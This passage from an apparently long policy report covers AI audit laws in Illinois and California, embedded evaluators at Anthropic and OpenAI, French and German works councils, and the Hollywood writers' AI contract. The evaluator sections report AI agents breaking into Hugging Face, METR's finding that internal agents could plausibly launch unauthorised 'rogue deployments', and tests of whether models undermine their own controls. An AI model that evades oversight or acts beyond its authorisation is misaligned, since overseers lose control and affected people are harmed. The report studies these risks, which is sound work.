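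A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, only auditors on a public register may audit compliance with California's AI rules. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from assessing their own work, from using staff who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months, and from negotiating for a job there during the audit. An earlier version would also have banned them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature dropped this, so they can apply as soon as the audit ends.

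Any person may report misconduct by a registered auditor. The agency may investigate but does not have to, and it can remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the Attorney General. Of the American audit rules discussed here, this comes closest to giving outsiders a way to challenge an audit. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the audit report only to the company. That report must list what the auditor did not examine and what evidence was missing, which an outsider would need to know in order to complain.

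Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own independence rules instead of those in AB 1405. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it passes the case to the state's accountancy board.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

While legislators were setting audit dates for 2028 and 2029, two companies let outside evaluators into their offices. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give evaluators the same access as employees. Companies also promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

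The argument for putting evaluators inside AI companies is that they miss some risks when they work from outside. Until recently, they often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while a company's own staff are using an unreleased model. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the events of July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

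In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own results. Anthropic cannot veto them, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to redact some sensitive information.

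A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their assignments are narrower. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

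| | Illinois audit | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | State law, from 2028 | Agreement, October 2026 | Agreements, November 2026 |
| Subject | Compliance with the Act and the developer's own framework | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | A topic agreed with each assessor |
| Who publishes | The developer | METR | The assessor |
| What the company may hold back | Trade secrets and security-related details | Some sensitive details, but it has no veto | Confidential details; it may also ask for a delay |
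| Penalty if the company refuses | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None in law | None in law |

Many safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's programme falls far short of Altman's promise, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also calls it much more restrictive than he had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that it does not amount to employee-level access, though he thinks it may satisfy the White House Accord. He also praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this.

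That last point is why the programme deserves credit but gives so little security. By early December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits might prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users, or whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo could complain in public because it had insisted on a right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, but it had no right to the wider access.

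### What METR saw and the public did not

In early 2026, METR, an outside group, examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents could not yet have made such deployments hard to shut down. The public would want to know about this risk, and no test of a released chatbot could have established it. But the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

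According to METR, one of its employees also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In this case, the access probably made a practical difference, because a company has good reason to fix vulnerabilities found by an attacker it invited.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are safe enough to use. METR reviewed a section of the February 2026 report, using a version with five passages that are not in the public one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) then revised its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

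In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help rival developers. Outsiders can read METR's main conclusions, which it was free to publish, but can't check most of the reasoning behind them.

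Anthropic's concern is reasonable, and the agreement handled it better than the Illinois Act does. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Under the Illinois Act, the developer describes its own redactions and may bind the auditor to confidentiality. The Act gives the auditor no explicit right to tell the public that important material was redacted. Illinois could add that right without exposing trade secrets.

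### Too few auditors

The same organisations appear repeatedly in these arrangements. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI and has also assessed Google and Meta. Its team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have six people each. When the Illinois duty begins, each large frontier developer will need an auditor who has experience with specialists in frontier safety, and there may not be enough of them. California's register will not open until a year later, and even then it may not help an Illinois auditor much, because it covers audits of compliance with California law.

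The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already allows for the shortage of evaluators. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test any model that may pose systemic risks. They may skip this if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and find nobody suitable. If they find nobody, they must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This rule is sensible for a young profession, but it lets a developer meet the commitment without any outside evaluation.

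Large consulting and accounting firms have the staff to fill the gap, and Anthropic already works with the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. But many of these firms also earn money by helping clients adopt AI. The Illinois Act forbids a "financial interest" between auditor and developer without defining the term, so it is unclear how much other business an auditor may do with the developer. Another risk is that auditors will check only that a procedure exists, as accounting firms often did under the Digital Services Act. That would be an easy way to audit a developer against its own framework.

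As with the Digital Services Act, the state could choose the auditors and bill the companies. Illinois could adapt an existing levy that makes large frontier developers share the state's costs of administering the Illinois Act. Officials could then assign the few available experts where they are most needed, though this would not increase the number of experts.

### Does the Attorney General act for the affected public?

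Supporters of the Illinois Act would say that it does include affected people. The Act's sponsor, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, described it as a way to put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The escape of an engineered virus would affect the whole public, not only the users of one chatbot. The Attorney General, whom Illinois voters elect, acts for the public.

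This argument is much stronger for catastrophic risk than for hiring software. A rejected applicant has been harmed herself and knows things about her case that an official does not, whereas nobody has a special claim to speak for the potential victims of a pandemic. Private lawsuits are also poorly suited to preventing a disaster, because American courts usually require a concrete injury before they will hear a case. Few citizens could evaluate a developer's security or should have access to all its details. A public official can hire experts, keep the details confidential and sue before anyone is hurt.

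But an Attorney General needs adequate information and some pressure to act in order to represent the public well, and the Act provides little of either. The company redacts the reports before they arrive. The Attorney General does not have to open a case after a bad audit, or explain a decision not to. Voters can elect someone else next time, but few will base their vote on a redacted compliance report. People outside Illinois cannot vote in that election, even though a catastrophe could affect them too.

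The Act requires each frontier developer to publish a way for the public to contact it, but doesn't require the developer to reply. People can also tell the state about a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over a model that causes injury. Officials "shall" review incident reports from developers, but "may" review those from the public.

Employees responsible for handling serious safety incidents have stronger rights. If one of them reports a substantial danger through a large developer's internal channel, the company must update her every month on its response. It may not retaliate against her for going to the authorities. The Act gives no one else outside the company's management, the auditor and the state a right to an answer, and these employees are well placed to know when an audit has missed something.

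The Act rules out private enforcement altogether. It leaves people's rights under other laws intact, so someone injured by an AI model can still bring an ordinary lawsuit and use the published audit as evidence. Letting people sue over any part of the Act would probably go too far, since courts would have to judge secret risk assessments at the request of anyone with a grievance. A narrower right would avoid this by letting any resident sue a developer that has failed to commission its yearly audit or to post the report. The judge would need only to check the company's website, which takes no AI expertise or confidential documents.

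For now, the audits give affected people information but very little leverage. How much the public benefits depends on what the developer leaves in the report and what the Attorney General does with it.

### Who else may regulate the same models

The Act makes regulating frontier models an exclusive power of the state, so people in Illinois cannot get stronger rules from Chicago or any other municipality. A city could not, for example, require public hearings on how a frontier developer manages its risks.

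The federal government could do the same to Illinois. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for a national law that would displace many of them. The order cannot override a state law by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit. The Illinois Act is still due to take effect on 1 January 2027, a year before its audits begin.

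The Illinois law matters outside the state because developers release the same models across the country and anyone can read a published audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois, California and New York laws together as a de facto national standard. Only the Illinois law requires a yearly audit, so if it were no longer in force, the other two would not fill the gap.

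Under the Act, if the federal government adopts rules that are at least as strict, including independent audits, Illinois can designate them. A developer that follows the designated rules will then count as complying with Illinois law to that extent. But Congress can override the Act without the state's agreement. It could forbid states to regulate frontier models without requiring audits itself, possibly before any auditor has completed a report under the Act.

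## Works councils in France and Germany

On 14 February 2025, a court in Nanterre, outside Paris, ordered an employer to stop using several AI tools until the works council elected by its staff had given its opinion on them. A French works council can take its employer to court itself, whereas people in Illinois depend on their Attorney General to act on a bad audit. A German works council can refuse its consent to some kinds of software.

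### The Nanterre order

The employer was the insurer MetLife Europe, according to an online copy of the order, Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Metlife Europe Designated Activity Company* (2025). Its new tools included Synthesia, which generates videos with artificial presenters, and Finovox, which checks documents for signs of forgery.

*Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, gives the sequence of events. In January 2024 the company told the council about its plan. The council asked several times for a formal consultation, but the company replied that it only had to inform the council. The council sued in June, and the company opened a consultation in September. But employees were already using the tools, so in November the council went back to court and asked for a suspension.

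MetLife argued that it was only testing the tools and had not yet introduced them. The judge disagreed because all the employees concerned were already using the tools, at least in part, under real working conditions. The "pilot" was therefore the first stage of the introduction, not an experiment that the company needed to prepare its plan.

MetLife also argued that the consultation was over because its two-month limit had passed. The judge found that the consultation was still running when the council went to court. He suspended the tools until it ended, with a penalty of €1,000 a day for non-compliance. He also awarded the council €5,000 in provisional damages, according to Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), a French employment-law weekly.

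### An advisory opinion that the employer must wait for

In French firms with at least 50 employees, the employer must consult the works council, the *comité social et économique*, before introducing new technology. The council's opinion is only advisory, so the employer can give its reasons for rejecting even a unanimous objection and start using the software the next day.

This is still consultation, the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder. But a French employer must consult the works council and wait for its answer, whereas OpenAI could decide whether to ask the public about its Model Spec and when to stop listening. If the employer does not wait, the council can go to an urgent-applications judge, who can act quickly against an obvious breach of the law. The Cour de cassation (2024), France's highest court for employment cases, confirmed that such a judge may suspend a measure until the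 employer has consulted the council.

The council is also entitled to precise written information, enough time to examine it and a reasoned reply to its comments. If documents are missing, it can ask a court to make the employer hand them over. Affected people have no comparable right to the impact assessments that the EU's AI Act requires.

The council normally has one month to give its opinion, or two if it appoints an expert, according to Mondaq's *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation*. If it does not respond in time, it is treated as having given a negative opinion, so it cannot block a project by refusing to answer. Requesting missing documents does not suspend the deadline, but a judge may extend it if the council applies before it passes.

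For a consultation on new technology, the employer pays 80% of the expert's fee and the council pays 20%, out of an operating budget that the employer must also fund. This puts the council in a much better position than the neighbourhood representatives in Arnstein's article, who had no technical advisers. The employer can still ask a court to cancel the expert's appointment or reduce the cost.

In practice, the law delays the software only if somebody sues. MetLife's council obtained its suspension 13 months after first hearing of the tools. The penalties are also small. In a later case against CS Group, a software company with 2,241 employees, Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026) set penalties of €500 a day for up to 90 days on each of two orders, a maximum of €90,000 in total. Obstructing a works council is also a crime, but the fine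 is €7,500, and the trade union federation Solidaires concedes in its guide for councils that such sums are often too small to trouble a large company.

A company that defies a court order risks more than the penalty, including the goodwill of its staff. CS Group voluntarily stopped its roll-out while it waited for the judge to rule.

### Where French judges draw the line

French judges have now ruled on quite different tools, and they have not always sided with the council.

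| Court and date | Tool | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, January 2024 | Trial of a platform for recording time spent on tasks | Consultation required | The company had already decided to introduce a new system |
| Nanterre, February 2025 | MetLife's AI tools | Suspended | Staff were already using them in real work |
| Créteil, July 2025 | Generative AI at a trade press group | Suspended | It was new technology |
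| Paris, September 2025 | France Télévisions' platform for generative AI | Suspended | First introduction, open to all staff |
| Paris, September 2025 | France Télévisions' upgraded HR chatbot | Not suspended | The council had been consulted on the first version |
| Nanterre, January 2026 | CS Group's skills software | Suspended | Managers would use it to appraise all staff |
| Paris, February 2026 | Microsoft's Copilot assistant | No consultation required | Voluntary four-month trial with little effect on work |
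| Paris Court of Appeal, May 2026 | ChatGPT and an in-house editorial assistant | Suspended | New to the company, even if common elsewhere |

In the France Télévisions case, a judge allowed one tool and suspended another in the same order, Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025). The first tool, MedIAGen, gives employees of the public broadcaster secure access to generative AI and lets them build assistants for particular tasks. About 800 people had used it since spring 2024, and the broadcaster wanted to offer it to everyone. It argued that use was optional and that many staff were already visiting AI websites on their own.

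The judge ruled that any technology using AI is clearly new technology, and that it only has to be likely to affect employees for consultation to be required. France Télévisions had itself presented greater operational efficiency as an aim, and it planned to train people before giving them access. She ordered a consultation and suspended the roll-out, with a penalty of €1,500 a day for up to six months.

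The second tool, Raiponse, is a chatbot that answers employees' questions about matters such as leave. The council had given an opinion on an earlier version in 2022. The new version ran on a large language model, which the company described as merely a better technique for processing language. The judge found that the new version added topics and documents, but that the council had not shown that it added any function that would affect employees.

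The order is less convincing on the risk of wrong answers. The minutes of a council meeting recorded a worry that the new chatbot might misinterpret the rules and lead people to give up rights they had. The judge answered that this risk already existed because the old version was right only about 85% of the time. But that figure does not show how often the new version is wrong, or whether its mistakes are harder to spot.

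In the CS Group case, the judge reached the opposite result. The company's old software for recording employees' skills already used AI, and she accepted that its replacements seemed to do little more. But only two business units had used the old software, while the new programs were for everybody, and managers planned to use the data in annual appraisals and project assignments. How management uses a program's output can therefore matter more than how the program works.

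The Copilot ruling of February 2026 favours employers on two points. According to CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important*, the judge held that a voluntary four-month trial did not require consultation, and that the council's fears of job losses and more intense work were only hypothetical. The second finding is difficult for a council to rebut, because it can hardly prove such effects before anyone has used the tool.

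The ruling may not apply widely, though. The council had relied on a rule about important changes to working conditions, not the separate rule about new technology, but CMS thinks the council would have lost under either. In May the Paris Court of Appeal took a broader view of new technology in a case about a specialist media company, summarised in Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026). The court found it enough that the tools were new to the company and likely to change employees' tasks substantially, even though some employees had used AI on their own initiative.

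At present, an employer can probably run a short, voluntary trial without consulting the works council, or upgrade a tool without consulting it again. It must consult the council before making a new AI tool part of ordinary work or starting to use an existing one to evaluate people. The boundary between a trial and a first introduction is still vague, and employers have an incentive to call everything a trial. Some recent collective agreements reduce this problem by requiring the employer to inform the council before a trial begins.

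Unions also invoke the duty to consult without going to court. On 30 September 2026, a union at RATP, the Paris transport operator, accused management of introducing AI without consulting staff representatives. According to ActuIA's *IA à la RATP* (2026), the union used a warning procedure that obliges management to meet it within five working days. Staff elections three weeks later gave the union another reason to raise the subject, but the earlier rulings made the threat of a lawsuit credible.

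### Consent and deadlock in Germany

German works councils have a stronger right than French ones, but over a narrower range of software. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's consent to introduce or use technical equipment for monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. The German courts have long applied this to any equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Most workplace software records who did what and when, so the right still covers much of it.

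If the two sides cannot agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation board. Each side appoints the same number of members, and a neutral chair presides. If they cannot agree on a chair, the labour court appoints one. The chair abstains from the first vote but takes part in a second if the first is tied. The board's decision replaces the missing agreement, and the employer pays for the proceedings. Either side can challenge the decision in court if the board has exceeded its discretion.

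Suppose a call centre wants software that transcribes every call and scores each agent on how well she solved the customer's problem. In France the company could consult the council, wait two months and start scoring. In Germany it needs the council's agreement or a decision by the conciliation board, and the council can ask a court to stop the company from going ahead without either. The council might accept the transcripts but reject individual scores, and the board might settle on average scores for whole teams.

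In Arnstein's terms, the council and the employer are in a partnership. The council cannot block the software permanently, because the board may approve it over the council's objections. But the employer does not have the sort of sole discretion that Maas and Moreno Inglés objected to.

Since 2021 German law has also made it easier for councils to get technical help. A council normally has to show that it needs an outside expert, but the law now presumes this need when the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The employer pays the expert, but the council and the employer still have to agree on the person and the fee, which can take time.

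Public offices have staff councils under separate laws, and the federal law for them lacks these provisions on AI. Zöllner (2024) reports in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb* that the omission has surprised some observers, who want legislators to correct it.

### ChatGPT on private accounts

The German right depends on whether the employer can monitor people, and a decision by the Hamburg labour court on 16 January 2024 shows its limits. The employer, a global manufacturer of medical technology, encouraged staff to use ChatGPT at work if they wished. It published guidelines and a manual, according to Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024). Employees had to use private accounts at their own expense. Fingerle and Schubert (2024) report that the works council sought an injunction to ban the use of ChatGPT and similar tools and to make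 the company remove its guidance from the intranet.

The court refused because the guidelines covered how employees do their work, which an employer may decide alone, and not how they behave towards each other, which would have required the council's consent. The council's right over monitoring did not apply either, because the company had not installed ChatGPT and could not see who used it, when or for what. Although OpenAI might collect this information, it was not the employer.

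This reasoning fits the purpose of section 87, which is to protect employees from surveillance by their employer. But it means that a company probably needs the council's consent to buy business accounts with central administration and usage records, while it may not need consent to have its staff use private accounts. Private accounts are worse for employees, who have to pay for them, and probably for the security of the company's data.

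A French council would have had a better chance. The media company in the Paris appeal had also regulated ChatGPT use through an internal policy, and the court required it to consult its works council. The French right covers more kinds of AI because it applies whether or not a system monitors employees, but it gives the council less power.

The Hamburg decision came from a lower court in urgent proceedings and concerned an unusual arrangement. Six months later, Germany's Federal Labour Court confirmed that it still interprets monitoring broadly. It held that a headset system that let supervisors listen to conversations among shop staff was subject to co-determination, even though the system recorded nothing. An AI assistant that stores every question under an employee's name seems a clearer case of monitoring.

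### What councils obtain

In Germany, co-determination usually results in a written agreement between the works council and the employer. Agreements on software commonly specify what data the system may record and who may see it. They often forbid managers to use the data to assess individuals, and require new talks when the vendor adds functions. Agreements on AI may also provide for training or require that a person make decisions about staff. Employees can rely on such an agreement in court, so it protects them much more than a company's AI principles would.

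These terms mostly concern how the employer uses a system. A council that expects AI to eliminate jobs has no equivalent power over the decision to cut them. It can negotiate about the cuts and, if they are large enough, insist on compensation. It can also delay approving the software until the employer makes concessions on jobs, but this is a bargaining tactic, not a right.

There is some evidence that councils affect which technology firms adopt. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019), in *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?*, used a 2016 survey of German workplaces. Workplaces with a council had less digital technology on average, but councils were associated with more of it where many employees did physically demanding work. This suggests that councils are selective about technology, although the data predate today's generative AI.

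The best-documented French example is more discouraging. The Créteil order of July 2025 concerned two subsidiaries of Infopro Digital, a publisher of trade magazines. The staff's representatives gave their side of what followed in *Déploiement des outils d'intelligence artificielle générative (IAg) à Infopro Digital* (2025), a statement on the website of the journalists' union SNJ-CGT. They say management interpreted the order narrowly and switched off only two tools, ChatGPT and one called Digi, at the end of August, six weeks after the ruling.

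The councils hired an expert firm, which spent two months studying how employees used AI. The firm reported that employees were poorly informed and untrained, and that management had no idea how AI would affect their jobs. Both councils gave negative opinions. Management rejected their requests for a charter on AI and for regular consultations as the project developed, and promised only a training plan. By early December it had switched the two tools back on.

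In May 2026 Infopro announced that it planned to cut the jobs of all 19 sub-editors with permanent contracts at the two subsidiaries and create five posts for editors who would work with AI across 26 titles. SNJ-CGT's *Infopro Digital : comment licencier économiquement avec 27% de marge ?* (2026) points out that the company had spent months denying that AI was a new technology and then cited "technological change" to justify the cuts.

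The lawsuit delayed two tools by about three months and produced two expert reports that employees could use in later disputes, but it did not give the councils a say over the jobs. This is what one would expect when councils have a right to delay a decision but not to change it. However, one company's experience cannot show what usually happens, and an employer that wants to avoid a lawsuit may make concessions that never become public.

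### The Scandinavian union projects

Participatory design, the tradition behind many of today's participatory AI projects, grew out of similar conflicts. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces it to projects that researchers and trade unions ran together in Scandinavia in the 1970s. Workers feared that computers would replace them or make their skills worthless. The researchers treated them as experts in their own work and helped them develop alternatives to the systems management proposed.

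In one of the first projects, the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Norwegian metalworkers' union, whose members studied the planning and control systems in their factories and worked out their own demands. The union movement then won agreements that gave employees information about new computer systems and let them elect representatives who specialised in the subject. In the 1980s, researchers and Nordic graphic workers worked together in the UTOPIA project to design computer tools for newspaper production. The graphic workers faced an earlier version of the problem that Infopro's sub-editors face.

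Elmqvist and colleagues, citing Nygaard's account, write that employees resisted change less when they had influence over it. Nygaard was not a neutral judge of his own project, but the claim is plausible.

Scandinavian workers had bargaining power before the researchers arrived, through strong unions and laws that obliged employers to negotiate. As participatory design spread to other countries and to private companies, its workshops and prototypes were easier to copy than those unions and laws. That helps to explain why none of the 80 projects studied by Delgado and colleagues let participants rule out AI.

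### The EU Platform Work Directive

Algorithms manage couriers and drivers who get their jobs through an app. These workers often have no works council because the platform treats them as self-employed. The EU's Platform Work Directive addresses both problems, and each member state must turn its rules into national law by 2 December 2026.

If a platform controls how people work, the directive presumes that they are its employees unless the platform proves otherwise. *A window of opportunity at risk*, an article on Germany's plans, notes that earlier drafts listed specific signs of control, but the final text leaves each state to define the conditions.

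The rules on algorithmic management cover most platform workers whether or not they are employees:

- A platform may not process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or collect data while she is not working or offering to work.
- It must tell workers and their representatives which automated systems it uses and what these systems take into account.
- A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons.
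- The worker can ask for a review of such a decision and must receive a reasoned answer within two weeks.
- At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its systems affect workers, with their representatives involved.

The directive also strengthens the GDPR's duty to consult people on data protection impact assessments. The GDPR requires consultation only "where appropriate", but the directive requires a platform to seek the views of its workers and their representatives, and to give the representatives the finished assessment. The platform does not have to act on those views.

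Platforms must consult their employees' representatives before introducing or substantially changing automated monitoring or decision-making. The representatives can bring in an expert, and the platform pays for the expert if it has more than 250 workers in the country. This resembles the French arrangement but applies only to people who count as employees, so who is covered depends largely on how each state writes the presumption of employment.

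The deadline passed only days ago, so there is no reliable count yet of the states that met it. In May 2026 the German government was still drafting its law and had no plans to extend the rules to other workplaces, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). Delay hurts workers more than platforms, because until a state has passed its law, a courier generally cannot invoke the directive in court against a private company.

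### People without a council

German employees can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff, but somebody has to organise the election, and fewer than one in ten eligible private workplaces has a council. These are mostly the larger workplaces, so councils represent roughly two fifths of employees. In France, the duty to consult on new technology starts at 50 employees. Staff in smaller firms may still receive notice of high-risk systems under the AI Act once those rules apply, but notice gives them no power to delay a system's introduction.

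Works councils also represent only the people who already work for the firm. In France, an employer must inform the council before using software that helps to select job applicants, but it doesn't have to consult the council for that reason alone. German councils have more power, because an employer needs their consent to its guidelines for selecting new staff, including guidelines that an AI system has drawn up. Even so, applicants whom the software rejects have no vote for the council and cannot make it act. Its members may reasonably care more about their colleagues' workload than about them.

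The gap is wider for customers and for people who depend on public services. The staff council of a welfare office might obtain a rule that bars software from measuring how fast each official works. The same software could still wrongly reduce claimants' benefits, and claimants would not be represented in the negotiations.

A works council negotiates with its employer, who has often bought the AI from somebody else. France Télévisions' council could delay the platform that gives employees access to commercial AI models, but it had no say in how the developers trained them. Elmqvist and colleagues accept that training the largest models is too expensive for any community-based process to realistically influence. They focus on the systems that organisations build on top of these models, where local knowledge can still change the design.

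Councils may influence vendors indirectly, since a vendor that wants German customers has a reason to let employers hide data about individual employees. But to change what a developer does with people's work before any employer buys the model, workers would need an agreement that covers the developer.

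## The Hollywood writers' contract

In 2023, film and television writers in the United States went on strike for 148 days and won a contract that limits how studios may use AI on scripts. For example, a studio that hands a writer an AI-generated screenplay must pay her as if she had started from nothing. The contract binds the studios that signed it, but not the companies that develop AI models. When the writers asked in 2026 to be paid for AI training on their scripts, they won only the right to hear about some training deals and discuss them.

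### Bargaining under US labour law

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), a pair of allied unions, negotiates jointly with an alliance of the studios. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 requires an employer to bargain in good faith with its employees' union over pay, hours and other working conditions, but does not require the employer to agree to anything. If the talks fail, the Act protects the right to strike. The employer may hire replacements but may not dismiss anyone for striking.

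The Act does not say whether an employer must bargain over AI. Courts let employers make some decisions about the direction of the business alone, as long as they bargain over the effects on staff. Courts could treat using AI to write scripts as one of these decisions or as one that employers must bargain over. Before the strike, the studios didn't want AI protections in the contract, arguing that they were not yet sure how they would use the technology, according to TheWrap's *WGA’s Crunched Health Plan Takes Center Stage as First Post-Strike Contract Talks*. The Guild had to strike, whereas a German works council can take some disputes of this kind to a conciliation board.

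The union can enforce a signed contract by filing a grievance against a studio that breaks its terms. If the two sides cannot settle, an arbitrator makes a binding decision, which courts rarely overturn. Under *Article 11* (2024) of the writers' contract, the Guild starts a claim for unpaid compensation on the writer's behalf. The writer does not have to face the studio alone, but she depends on the Guild to take up her case.

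### How the 2023 contract treats AI text

The Guild had demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that AI text not count as source material, and that nobody train AI on writers' work, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. The contract largely meets the first two demands, though indirectly. Its Article 72, in the text published by WGA (2023), removes most of the money a studio would save by using AI-generated scripts but doesn't ban them outright.

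Suppose a studio generates a screenplay with a chatbot and hires a writer, Ana, to improve it. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) explains that writers had feared this arrangement because revising a script pays much less than writing one. Under Article 72, the AI draft does not count as "assigned material", meaning existing work that a writer receives to revise or adapt. The studio must therefore pay Ana at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus a supplement for working without assigned material.

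The AI draft is not "source material" either, as a novel would be, so it cannot reduce Ana's writing credit, which affects what she earns when the film is shown again. The studio also cannot use it to deny her the "separated rights" that the writer of an original script keeps, which can include the right to publish the story as a book and to be paid for a sequel. If the studio later hires a second writer, Ben, to revise Ana's screenplay, it can pay him the lower rewrite fee because he is revising a person's work.

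Article 72 covers only AI text that nobody has published or used before. A studio might therefore put the chatbot's story online and then present it as source material. The contract forbids publishing AI text to evade the rules, but the Guild would have to prove that this was the studio's purpose.

The studio may not require Ana to write with a program such as ChatGPT, though it may require software that generates no script text, such as a plagiarism checker. Ana may use ChatGPT only if the studio consents and she follows its policies, but the result then counts as her own writing.

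The studio must also tell Ana that the draft it gave her came from AI. The Guild's guide for members, *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, includes AI-generated notes among the things a studio must disclose. But the contract mentions only AI text that the studio instructs a writer to use as the basis for a script. If an executive sends Ana two pages of a chatbot's comments on her second act, an arbitrator might have to decide whether the duty applies.

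### Training on writers' scripts

The Guild did not win its third demand. August and his fellow negotiators discussed what they called the "Nora Ephron Problem", in which a company feeds Ephron's screenplays into a model and generates a new one in her voice (August, 2023, *My history with AI*). Article 72 does not forbid this. Both sides reserved their legal rights, and the Guild may still argue that training on a script infringes rights the writer has kept.

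That argument is difficult because most screenwriters are employees, and under US copyright law the employer usually owns what an employee writes. If an AI developer copies a script without permission, normally only the studio can sue.

In December 2024 the Guild asked seven studios to take legal action against AI companies. *The Atlantic* had reported that companies including Meta and Anthropic used a training dataset with subtitles from thousands of films and television episodes. The studios declined to comment or did not reply when the Los Angeles Times (2024) asked about the Guild's letter. The contract had no specific protection against training, so the Guild relied on an older clause under which studios hold certain writers' rights "in trust", according to TheWrap's *WGA Calls on Studios to Take ‘Immediate Legal Action’ on AI Companies*. Six months later Disney and Universal sued the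 image generator Midjourney over pictures of their characters, not over scripts.

### What the studios did under the contract

Article 72 lets the Guild call each studio, at least twice a year, to a confidential meeting about the studio's use of AI. The Guild has met every major studio and seen no evidence that they generate scripts with AI or assign writers to work on AI text, according to its magazine, Written By. Before the 2026 talks, August said the protections "have held up", as quoted in The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI*. The Guild's overview, *Artificial Intelligence*, updated in November 2026, mentions no grievance or arbitration over Article 72. None seems to have become public, but there may have been some, since arbitration is usually private.

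This is fairly good evidence that the studios have complied, since the Guild would have every reason to publicise a violation. It is weaker evidence that they complied because of the contract. Studios want to own their films, and US copyright protects only works with a human author, so an AI-generated script is a legal risk even without Article 72. Some violations would also be hard to detect. For example, an executive could develop a plot with a chatbot and give it to a writer as his own idea.

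### The 2026 contract

In December 2025 Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to let its video generator, Sora, make clips with Disney characters, according to TheWrap's *Unions Raise Flag on Disney-OpenAI Deal’s Infringement Concerns*. The Guild thought the agreement appeared to sanction the theft of its members' work, but the writers' contract gave it only the right to a meeting. WGAE, the Guild's eastern branch, said the Guild planned to use the meeting "to probe the terms".

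August argued that writers should be paid when a studio licenses their work to an AI company, because studios already pay them for reusing their work in other ways. The Guild entered the 2026 talks seeking payment for both training and the trained models' output.

The Guild settled after roughly three weeks (Fortune, 2026) and did not get the payment. The new clause (WGA, 2026) requires a studio to notify the Guild in writing when it sells certain licences for AI training. If the Guild asks, the studio must also meet to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". The clause covers only paid licences to outside companies for training publicly available AI systems.

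| What happens to the scripts | Must the studio notify the Guild? |
|---|---|
| A studio sells a developer a licence to train a public video generator on them | Yes |
| A studio trains its own model on them | No |
| A developer trains a private model on them for the studio | Probably not |
| A studio licenses characters from them to a video generator but forbids training | Probably not |
| A developer copies them without a licence | No |

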